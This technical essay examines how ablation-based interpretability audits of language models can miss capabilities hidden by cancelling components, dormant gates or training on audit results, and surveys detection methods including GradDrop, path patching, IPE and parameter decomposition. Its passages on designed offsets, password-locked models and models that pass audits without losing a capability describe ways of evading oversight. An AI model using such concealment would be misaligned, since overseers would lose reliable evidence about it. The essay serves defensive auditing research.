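Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that the measure-zero argument assumes parameters are drawn at random. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but we come across them all the time because we don't pick numbers at random. Similarly, some systems exist only because their parameters are balanced.

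Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the cells' ion balance steady. Over the range of conditions the slugs live in, salinity outside and inside the cells can look unrelated despite several causal connections between them. The surviving slugs have well-matched pumps because those with badly matched pumps would have died.

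Weinberger (2023) argues in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness differently from cancelling paths. Weinberger analyses the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, and expects such violations to be widespread.

The analogy with neural networks is limited because a governor keeps correcting the engine while it runs. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only forward, so M can't use the final output to adjust its response to C. Training makes the corrections instead, by changing the weights to reduce errors in the output. This can balance C and M, but only on the kinds of input that appear in training, and only if an imbalance there increases the error.

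### What ordinary training would favour

Many training procedures include a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it does enough to reduce the training error.

Suppose C and M cancel on every input, with w = v = 3, and the penalty shrinks both by 0.1% per step. They still cancel after each step, so shrinking them doesn't increase the error and nothing opposes it. After 10,000 steps, both strengths are about 0.00014. The penalty would therefore gradually remove both a useless mechanism and the offset that hides it.

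Uhler and colleagues point out that near violations of faithfulness become more common when coefficients cluster around zero. A weight penalty pushes coefficients toward zero, but many of the extra null results would conceal nothing, because they would come from components that have little effect by any route.

The mechanism would survive if it reduced the error on some of the training inputs. The network would then need a gate, which could either switch C off on the other inputs or leave C on and let M cancel it. With w = 3, C's direct route adds 9 to the sum of squared weights in both cases, and M's opposing route adds another 9 in the second. M also has to match C closely, because any mismatch would disturb the output on ordinary inputs. Training under this kind of pressure should therefore tend to produce a dormant mechanism rather than an offset.

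In at least two situations, cancelling C's output later could be easier than switching C off. First, other components may need that output on ordinary inputs, as some in GELU-4L may need an early head's output before later heads erase it. Second, information about which kind of input the model is processing may become available only after C has acted. But if other components do depend on C, removing it would impair them, and an auditor who used a broad enough score would probably notice.

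### Fine-tuning an existing mechanism

Fine-tuning changes this argument because it starts from a trained model, which may already contain a strong mechanism that the developer wants to suppress. In the simplest version, C has w = 3, M has v = 0, and the training error is (w − v)². Each step lowers w and raises v by the same amount, so training ends with both at 1.5, the closest solution to the starting point. This solution is an offset, in which C is half as strong as before and M cancels what remains.

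In a real network, an effect passes through several weights in succession, and this favours routes that are already strong. Suppose each route's strength is the product of two equal weights. For very small training steps, the strengths then change at rates proportional to

change in w = −(w − v)w

change in v = +(w − v)v

The product wv stays constant, so both strengths end at √(wv).

| w at the start | v at the start | Both at the end |
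| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.73 |

Training mostly weakens C if M barely opposes it at the start, but a large offset remains if M already opposes C substantially. The second case may be common, since ordinary models contain many components that oppose others.

A weight penalty would eventually shrink these offsets too, but fine-tuning may be too short for that. Some fine-tuning methods also leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, so a penalty on the added weights would not shrink the original mechanism.

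### What preference training does to toxic output

There is some evidence about this from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(other)/p₀(other))])

Here p is a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other response, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

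In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B. They concluded that the abilities learned in earlier training were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and found a simple way to restore the toxic behaviour. They explained this mainly by a small number of neurons that write toxic content to the residual stream and become less active after DPO.

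Later work found this explanation incomplete. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* ablated the most toxic neurons and attributed only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to deactivating them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) then studied four models, using 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to find a direction in the residual stream that separates toxic from non-toxic text. They measured each neuron's contribution to toxicity by how far its output points in that direction.

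They patched neurons rather than ablating them, setting chosen neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO, and measured how toxic the model's text became. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the neurons that wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO into four groups, based on each neuron's alignment with that direction and whether its activity was positive or negative. We can combine these into two pairs: neurons that wrote toxicity before DPO, which DPO weakened, and neurons that already wrote against toxicity, which DPO strengthened. The table gives average toxicity scores, where higher means more toxic.

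| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Both weakened groups patched | All four groups patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

Patching the weakened groups alone reproduced 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and a little over 60% in Gemma and Mistral, but only 12% in Llama. DPO therefore seems to do both things the simple model predicts. Weakening the existing toxic output explains most of the reduction in the first three models, while stronger opposition appears to matter more in Llama.

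This comparison is less certain because the researchers always patched the weakened groups first. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size and contribute about equally to the change in the toxic direction. Yet patching the first group, which contains about 61,000 neurons, lowered the toxicity score by only 0.008, while adding the last lowered it by 0.113. The groups may interact, or the score may change little until the internal change is large. Either way, an auditor who patched only the first group could conclude that this group hardly mattered.

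DPO's changes also partly cancelled each other. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest wrote more. Patching only the neurons that wrote more made the original model's text more toxic. Yang and colleagues think this partial cancellation is why patching the four helpful groups reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral.

Some of this apparent opposition may come from treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers used three directions for GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another. They also didn't test whether the opposing neurons respond to each other, so the changes may be more like the independent P and Q than like C and M.

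### Many small changes

DPO made small changes to many neurons. The neurons' output directions hardly changed, and the typical change in activity ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral. Yang and colleagues could match DPO in Llama by changing the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in directions that reduced toxicity. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time would have little chance of noticing any of these changes, as with the thirty small components that shared M's function.

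*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that DPO made small, diffuse changes across many tokens and layers. The paper's method instead concentrated the changes in deeper layers and on the toxic tokens. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce diffuse changes, and the training objective can affect how easily an auditor could locate what changed.

Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities that remain after DPO as thinly masked, and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could reactivate them. This is closer to concealment than anything in the studies of ordinary models, because the model mostly doesn't show the capability on the tested prompts. But it doesn't demonstrate a concealing offset. None of these studies identified a gate, and Yang and colleagues patched the original model, so their results don't show what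 an ablation audit of the DPO-trained model would find.

### Training on audit results

The offsets discussed so far could arise without an audit influencing the model. But a developer might use an audit's results to decide how to train a model or which version to keep. A clean result is then weaker evidence, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

Suppose 10 models out of 100 have some unwanted mechanism, and an audit detects it in 8 of them, with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 8, 2 of the remaining 92 models have the mechanism, or about 2%. Suppose instead that the developer retrains the 8 until they pass, which removes the mechanism from 4 but in the other 4 changes only how it responds to the audit. All 100 models now pass, so a clean result no longer distinguishes the 6 that have the mechanism from the 94 that don't.

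The gate formula shows why a model can pass the audit without losing the capability. Ablating C measures a product that depends on C's activity, its direct effect and the opposition to it. Training might shrink this product by weakening C, which is what the developer wants. But it could also make C inactive on the tested inputs or increase the opposition there, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

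An offset would pass a test of C alone but fail a full zero-ablation sweep, which also tests M. A dormant mechanism would pass both. Training against the sweep might therefore make offsets less likely but still leave the developer with a hidden dormant mechanism.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training on the results of an internal inspection, though not on ablations. In one condition, a probe that reads the model's activations determines which of two responses is preferred, and the model then trains on those preferences with DPO. A second condition combines ten separately trained probes, and a third uses an ordinary toxicity classifier for comparison. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, since toxicity is easy to detect from the text itself, and proposes testing the approach against deception and dishonesty.

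In this setup, the probe only selects between responses, and DPO then changes their probabilities. Training therefore puts less direct pressure on the activations than if it adjusted them to lower the probe's score. But the probe's later score for the model would still not be independent evidence, because the probe influenced the model's training.

A developer who wants independent evidence could keep some tests out of both training and the choice between finished models. Repeatedly discarding versions that fail a test and keeping one that passes has a similar effect to training on the result. The reserved tests should also differ in kind from the training signal. If the only reserved test is the same ablation on new prompts from the same source, a mechanism that training has hidden on such prompts will probably stay hidden.

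### Deliberate design

The measure-zero argument does not apply to weights that someone chooses on purpose. The formula has solutions in which the two routes cancel on one set of inputs but not on another, so a designed offset is mathematically possible. Experiments would be needed to determine whether anyone could build one into a large language model without damaging its other behaviour.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) shows that the circuits researchers read from vision models can be manipulated, but this result doesn't concern offsets or language models. Password-locked models are trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They are evidence that training can gate a capability, but not that it does so by cancellation.

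None of the studies discussed here documents a language model that learned, or was given, an offset that hides a capability from ablation, but none was designed to look for one.

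## Which interventions expose an offset that single ablation misses?

In the first invented network, C adds 3 to the score and M reads C and subtracts 3, so zero-ablating C leaves the score at 5. An auditor who zero-ablated every component in turn would find M, unless its effect were spread across many small components. But this would show only that M lowers the score, not that it does so in response to C. Other interventions can separate C's direct effect on the score from its effect through M. They range from methods that need almost no computation beyond ablating each component in turn to searches through combinations of components, which need the most.

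### Comparing direct and total effects

To measure C's direct effect, the auditor stops later components from reacting:

1. Run the model normally and record the output of every component after C.
2. Remove C and run the model again, overwriting each later component's output with its recorded value.
3. Compare the result with an ordinary ablation of C.

In the first network, step 2 gives a score of 2 (the last column of the four-network table), while ordinary ablation gives 5. C's other routes must therefore cancel its direct effect of 3.

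One normal run gives the direct effects of all components if the auditor holds the final normalisation fixed, because a component's direct contribution is whatever it writes to the final vector in the direction that the score measures. The ordinary ablation sweep has already given the total effects.

The main limitation, as Kramár and colleagues point out, is that components that work only through other components have no direct effect. This includes everything at earlier token positions, since the model's prediction comes from the last position. If C's helpful route ran through a component A and its opposing route ran through M, C's direct and total effects would both be zero.

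A gap between the two effects can also be harmless, as it seemed to be for the head in GELU-4L. The comparison reveals offsets but not whether they suppress a capability.

### Blocking one layer at a time

An offset between two indirect routes may show up if the auditor blocks one of them. Doing this for every component and every layer would take a great many runs. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch, according to Kramár and colleagues. They therefore start from *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

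estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) × (gradient of the score)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the component's output changes. Two forward runs and one backward pass to calculate the gradients give an estimate for every component. For C, the gradients are +1 through the direct route and −1 through M, which sum to zero, so the estimate is zero.

*GradDrop*, one of two corrections in their improved method AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers:

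1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, as if that output could not change.
2. Estimate every component's effect again.
3. After doing this for all L layers, add the absolute values of each component's estimates and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking a component's own layer always gives that component an estimate of zero.

Suppose the first network has 12 layers, and C and M are in different ones. Blocking M's layer leaves only C's direct route, which gives an estimate of magnitude 3. Blocking any other layer gives zero. GradDrop's result is therefore 3/11, or about 0.27, which is barely above the earlier threshold of 0.25, so an auditor should look at the separate estimates for each layer as well as the average. If M's effect were spread evenly over ten layers, blocking each one would give an estimate of 0.3, and the average would again be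 0.27.

GradDrop can miss an offset within one layer. If C is an attention head and M is the MLP in the same layer, blocking the layer's output blocks both. Gradients also describe only small changes and may be near zero at a gate that is firmly on or off. AtP\*'s other correction addresses a similar problem in attention by recalculating the attention weights after a patch instead of estimating them.

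Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asked for the country Barcelona is in and a contrasting prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching had badly underestimated the effects of several neurons. For the three most important ones that GradDrop corrected, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. If the total effect had the same sign as the direct one, other routes cancelled about 81% of the direct effect in the first neuron and 92% in the second. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Three neurons on one pair of prompts are a small sample, but they show that substantial cancellation occurs in a fairly large model.

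Unlike C, which has no total effect, each of these neurons changed the output noticeably when patched, and only the gradient estimate was wrong. GradDrop was designed to correct an estimate of single-component effects, so Kramár and colleagues check its results by patching the highest-ranked components one at a time. C would rank high, fail this check and be dismissed as a false positive.

An auditor should therefore use GradDrop to make a shortlist, then check it with another method. The obvious layer to hold fixed is the one that raised C's estimate when blocked. Removing C while keeping that layer at its normal output gives a score of 2, which confirms the offset.

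GradDrop requires L extra backward passes for each pair of prompts, or about half that if the calculation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs, because averaging over many prompts already reduced the estimation errors. Averaging doesn't reduce the error for C, because its routes cancel on every ordinary prompt.

### Changing one connection

Path patching is more precise, because it changes what one chosen receiver gets from C:

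1. Run the model normally and record every output.
2. Take C's contribution out of the receiver's input, leave the rest of that input alone, and calculate the receiver's new output.
3. Run the model again with the receiver's new output in place. C keeps its normal output, and components after the receiver respond as usual.

In the first network, C has two receivers, M and the final score.

| Connection changed | C contributes | M contributes | Score |
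| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +3 | −3 | 5 |
| C to the final score | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| C to M | +3 | 0 | 8 |
| Both (ordinary ablation of C) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The auditor sees each route's full effect and learns that M's contribution is a response to C. This also works if both routes are indirect, because the auditor can change C's connections to A and to M separately. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended method for connections partly because testing connections already reveals paths that cancel.

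The drawback is that there are many connections to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, so there are 9,504 connections from one head to a head in a later layer, before counting MLPs. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, count four runs per connection in the version that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit, or about 38,000 runs for each prompt. Gradients can again give a first estimate for every connection, so the auditor could run exact tests only on the most suspicious ones.

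Path patching can still miss an offset that begins after the patched connection. If M passed what it received from C to two later components with opposite effects, patching the connection from C to M would have no net effect. Path patching can also miss effects that are too small to notice individually. If thirty components shared M's role, patching each connection from C would change the score by only 0.1. Patching the connection from C to the final score would still reveal the offset, but not if the helpful route were also divided among thirty components.

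### Isolating a whole path

IPE, which stands for Isolating Path Effects, addresses the problem of changes that spread after the receiver. Brunello and colleagues object that path patching actually changes a whole set of paths that share a connection. IPE follows one complete path from the input to the logits. At each component on the path, it calculates how the output would change if only the previous component's message changed. For a path through a, b and c, the changes are:

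change from a = −(normal output of a)

change from b = b(normal input + change from a) − b(normal input)

change from c = c(normal input + change from b) − c(normal input)

The method then adds the last change to the final vector, and every other path keeps its normal effect. A second version starts by replacing the message with one from a contrasting prompt instead of removing it.

The first network has one path from the input through C to the score, and another through C and then M to the score. Removing the shorter path gives a score of 2, and removing the longer one gives 8. If M's output also went to other components, the effects through them would be measured as separate paths.

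Even a 12-layer model has millions of paths, too many to test them all. Brunello and colleagues therefore work backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its contribution passes a threshold. In their comparison with the known IOI circuit, a path's score is the amount by which removing it *lowers* the correct logit. M's path would score −3 and the search would discard it, so an auditor would need to apply the threshold to the absolute value of the score.

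Absolute values don't help when two routes cancel in the input to a later component N. If one route adds 3 to N's input and another subtracts 3, N may pass on nothing. A search that starts from the logits would then drop N and never examine the routes that feed it. The search relies on the assumption that a complete path contributes no more than its last part, which is false here. Redundancy is also a problem, because removing one path leaves the other to produce the same effect.

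IPE's results so far depend strongly on the model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the known circuit's components but only 47.6% of its connections. On a public benchmark, the contrasting-prompt version got a circuit-to-model distance of 0.02 for GPT-2, compared with 0.75 for a random circuit (lower is better). For the deeper Qwen2.5 on the same task, the distance was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few connections in Qwen, which suggests that auditors of large models should use IPE to examine parts of the network they already suspect rather than to search the whole network.

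### Removing random subsets

All these methods require the auditor to decide which components to hold fixed or which routes to follow. Random subset ablation needs no such choice. The auditor includes each component in a set with probability p, removes the whole set, and records the change in the score. After many repetitions, each component gets an estimate:

estimate = (average change when the set includes it) − (average change when the set does not)

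With p = 0.1, the two components in the first network produce these outcomes:

| Removed | Probability | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 |
| C only | 0.09 | 0 |
| M only | 0.09 | +3 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 |

When the set includes C, the change is always 0. When it doesn't, the average change is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because M is removed a tenth of the time. C's estimate is therefore −0.3, while single ablation gives 0.

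Kramár and colleagues use this method to estimate single-component effects, so for them the 0.3 is an error. They prove that if components interact only in pairs, the expected estimate is

single effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

They used p = 0.01 or 0.03 to keep the second term small, and found that larger values worked less well. An auditor looking for offsets wants to see the second term, and could run the procedure at two values of p to check whether the estimate changes. C's estimate would rise from only 0.03 at p = 0.01 to 0.3 at p = 0.1, which reveals an interaction of 3. But p can't be very large, because removing half the components at once would leave little of the model to test.

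The number of runs is manageable. If the changes had a standard deviation of 1, about 100 of 1,000 random sets with p = 0.1 would contain C, and C's estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1. An estimate of 0.3 would then be about three standard errors from zero, and the same 1,000 runs would provide estimates for every other component. The auditor would need more sets to get the same precision at the smaller value of p, since fewer would include any given component.

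Different kinds of interaction can give the same estimate. The redundant pair A and B also gives −0.3 for each component, since removing A has an effect only in the 10% of cases where B is also removed. Interactions can also cancel. If C had an interaction of +3 with one component and −3 with another, the two would sum to zero and the estimate wouldn't change with p.

### What the confidence bound covers

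The same random subsets provide the upper limits that Kramár and colleagues place on the effects of components they haven't tested individually. To see whether they can rule out an effect of size θ, they calculate

t = (θ − size of the estimate) / (standard error)

The auditor can rule out effects of size θ if t is large enough. Suppose a component's estimate is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.1. For 99% confidence in a large sample, t must reach about 2.33, so the smallest effect the auditor can rule out is 0.05 + 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.28. The limit for the whole group is the limit for the component with the weakest evidence.

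The calculation assumes *additivity*, meaning that removing a set changes the score by the sum of its members' separate effects. The first network violates this, since C's effect is 0 and M's is 3, but removing both has an effect of 0. Such a violation can make the limit too low. If a component had a single effect of +0.3 and interactions that summed to −3, its expected estimate at p = 0.1 would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. With enough samples, the auditor would wrongly rule out the +0.3 effect.

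Even a correct limit would cover only the removal of each component alone, so it would not rule out C's offset.

### Pairs and groups

Testing pairs directly shows *which* components interact, because the auditor can calculate the cross-interaction for each pair. For C and M it is +3.

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Testing every pair on 1,000 prompts takes about 10.3 million runs. The auditor can avoid most of these runs by testing only pairs that include a suspicious head. If the direct-effect comparison and GradDrop together flagged 20 heads, 2,670 pairs would include at least one of them.

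Ablating pairs of components is most useful where ablating them singly finds nothing, as with redundancy or a full backup. It is less useful when many components share a function. C's cross-interaction with any one of the thirty small components that share M's work is only 0.1, so the auditor would have to remove all thirty together.

Kramár and colleagues tried two ways of searching groups. Blocks, the simpler one, assigns components to groups at random, removes each group, and then tests individual components, starting in the groups with the largest effects. Hierarchical divides groups into smaller groups and keeps subdividing the most promising ones. If only one head out of 144 had any effect, and Hierarchical split each group into three, it would find that head in about 15 runs.

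Both methods can miss an offset if C and M fall into the same group, because removing them together changes nothing. This happens in 1 of 13 cases with 12 random groups of 12 heads, and in about a third of cases with three groups of 48. Reshuffling helps, since with three groups C and M would land together in all three independent shuffles only about 3.6% of the time. But even a successful search leads to M and not to C, because removing C alone has no effect. The auditor would still need to test M against other components to learn what it responds to.

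### Letting an adversary choose the set

The 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so nobody could test them all. Auditors can sample subsets at random or search for the one whose removal changes the output most.

Researchers already test combined ablations when they break a model's weights into simpler pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies one such method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each input, VPD looks for a small set of pieces that the model needs. The remaining pieces should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination without harming the output. An earlier method, from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), tests this with random combinations, while VPD uses combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

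This is a much stronger requirement than a null result for each piece separately. An auditor could apply it to ordinary components:

1. List the components that gave null results when removed alone.
2. Give each one a dial from 1 (intact) to 0 (removed), and leave the rest of the model untouched.
3. Adjust the dials step by step to make the output differ as much as possible from normal.
4. Repeat from several starting points, then confirm the worst combination by removing those components completely.

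Step 1 matters because an adversary who could remove anything would disable the components the model obviously needs. It also determines what the search can find. In the original first network, the list contains C but not M, since removing M changes the score by 3, and the adversary can do nothing with C alone. The sweep has already found M, so the auditor would do better to test what M responds to.

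The adversary is more useful if thirty components share M's work. The list then includes all thirty and C, and removing the thirty while keeping C raises the score to 8. A random search that removed each listed component with probability one half would often find part of this effect, but would hit the exact combination only about once in 2.1 billion tries. For the redundant pair, the adversary removes both A and B, which lowers the score from 5 to 2.

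The search depends on small steps having visible effects. Suppose ten components oppose C, and any one of them is enough to cancel it completely. Turning down nine of them changes nothing, so the search has no signal to follow. The search also misses dormant mechanisms, because their components are already inactive on the tested input. Failing to find a damaging combination is better evidence than a table of single ablations, but its strength depends on how good the search was.

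### When the intervention creates the effect

More powerful interventions also produce more misleading positive results. Removing M while C is active may put the network in a state that no input causes. The resulting score of 8 proves that C has a direct route to the output, but not that the model ever uses that route without M counteracting it.

The problem is clearest in *subspace patching*, where a researcher replaces only part of a component's output, such as the amount that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate it with a tiny network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values:

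h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network carries x to the output through h₃. The value h₁ is disconnected because its weight is zero, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

If a researcher patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the patch copies the sum h₁ + h₂ from another input but keeps the difference h₁ − h₂ and the value of h₃. If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, the sum becomes 5 and the difference remains 1, so h₁ is now 3 and h₂ is 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced x. The network doesn't normally use h₁ or h₂ to produce its output, but the patch changed the output because variation in the disconnected value, h₁, activated the dormant one, h₂.

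Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the IOI task. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP to carry information about which name came first, then patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A 100% reduction would remove the model's preference for the right name.

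| Patched part of the MLP | Reduction in the logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| All of it | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect the output. Most of the trained direction's effect depended on this disconnected activity. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream just after the layer reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% when the researchers used only the part of the direction that the name movers can read.

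### An artefact or an offset?

There is another way to describe the tiny network. The term 2 × h₂ equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), and both the sum and the difference normally equal x. The network can therefore be said to compute

output = x − x + x

In this description, two active directions in the same component cancel each other, and patching only one of them reveals the offset.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but consider it unlikely for GPT-2. They still found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the directions don't seem to reflect anything the MLP learned. They argue that almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction. Known circuits use few components, so it would be surprising if all these MLPs took part in the task. They also doubt that it is common for strong features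 to cancel almost exactly. They admit that these arguments can't rule out that a particular MLP plays a real role.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about how the network represents information, and the formula x − x + x as a legitimate description of a network that copies its input in two ways. They add that patching whole components can produce the same situation, so it isn't specific to subspaces.

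Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects plainly real directions. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect remains. For h₃ in the tiny network, they calculate that the connected part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because Wu and colleagues' calculation uses a vector shorter than one unit, while Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a length of one. With the vector rescaled, the output moves to 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but under the formula it reduces the loss. However, the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, since its connected part lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in a network with only one output,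 and this example doesn't settle whether the test works in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes about half of the logit difference could matter without changing the answer by itself.

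The usual checks for an artefact could also lead an auditor to dismiss a real offset. Makelov and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if patching a direction has a strong effect but patching the whole component has none. A component with two cancelling routes would produce the same pattern.

Both descriptions of the tiny network predict the same result for every intervention, so more tests on the same inputs may not resolve this, but tests on different inputs might. Makelov and colleagues define a direction as dormant if swapping in its values from other prompts in a chosen distribution has almost no effect, so a direction can be dormant on English questions but not on Welsh ones. The auditor could record h₂, or the balance between C and M, across a much wider range of text and look for inputs where it changes without any intervention. The auditor can then run the unmodified model on any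 such input to see what the model does.

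## What can weights, activations and retraining show without ablation?

An offset cancels C's net effect on the score but leaves other signs of C. C still writes to the residual stream, M's weights read what C writes, and the cancellation depends on two routes matching in strength. An auditor can look for C's output in the activations or for its connection to M in the weights. Retraining the model, or adding noise to it, might also upset the balance enough to bring out the capability.

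### What a probe can find

If C writes information about a chemical to the residual stream, an auditor with labelled examples can train a probe (a simple classifier) to recover that information, even though removing C leaves the score at 5.

The auditor has to choose where to probe, because a probe placed after M may miss what C wrote. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, starting at (0, 0), and the score depended on their sum. If C wrote (3, 0) and M wrote (−3, 0), the stream would return to (0, 0), and no probe after M could find C's output. If M wrote (0, −3) instead, the stream would hold (3, −3). The score would be the same, but a probe could still read C's output from the first number.

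Training a probe after every layer therefore makes sense, because a sudden drop in probe accuracy from one layer to the next would suggest an erasure like the one in GELU-4L.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The model may have computed it for another purpose, or the information may be easy to work out from the words in the prompt. Probes also require the auditor to know what to look for, which is a problem if the capability is unknown.

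### Finding connections in the weights

M can respond directly to C only if M's weights read from the direction C writes to. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the auditor can check this without finding an input on which the offset disappears.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how much can be learned from the weights. For each of the 81 later units in their dose study, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vector the core neuron writes and the vectors the later unit uses to read the stream. They expressed the result in standard deviations, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer.

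This number predicted fairly well which units responded most strongly when the researchers changed the core's signal. Its rank correlation with the size of the response was 0.73 over all 81 units, and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each of the four models. But it was about as closely related to how much a unit contributed in the unaltered model, so it may partly reflect how much a unit matters in general.

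The measure doesn't give the sign of the response, so it can't distinguish a component that offsets C's output from one that passes it on. This is expected because each neuron in these models multiplies two values it reads from the residual stream. The effect C's output has through one value depends on the other, which varies with the input.

The measure also covers only direct connections, so it would miss C influencing M through a third component. It would also find nothing between components P and Q, which oppose each other without being connected. It is mainly useful for narrowing a search, because comparing one component's output vector with the input weights of every later neuron takes a few matrix multiplications. The auditor can then use path patching on the closest matches to find which ones oppose C.

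### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

Heads and neurons may not be the right units to compare, since a mechanism can be spread over several of them. *Parameter decomposition* tries to find better units by splitting the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads the stream along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The VPD method trains the parts together with a second network that scores each part's importance on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).

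VPD requires the output to stay the same under *any* combination of removals among the unneeded parts. If P and Q cancel, removing both leaves the score at 5, so a method that only removed all the "unimportant" parts at once might discard them. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule requires keeping both, because removing either one alone changes the score.

For C and M, by contrast, the rule requires M to stay, because removing it raises the score to 8. But as long as M stays, removing C changes nothing, so VPD could mark C as unimportant. The auditor would then find M on the list of important parts but not C, which is needed to understand what M is for.

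Bushnaq and colleagues also calculate a second measure that could help, each part's *activation*, which is how strongly the current input excites it, regardless of any effect on the output. They note that a part may be strongly active but have little importance because other parts suppress its effect later. C would show this combination, but so would many harmless parts, since a network that stores more features than it has dimensions will have a lot of incidental activity.

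VPD split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer model into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were important at any one token. The important parts reproduced the model only roughly. When the researchers removed the rest, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.

The parts marked as unimportant weren't always safe to remove. The researchers searched for the combination of removals that most changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of this change may not matter in practice, because such a search can exploit random interference between parts that the model barely uses. But an auditor shouldn't treat an importance of zero as proof that a part does nothing.

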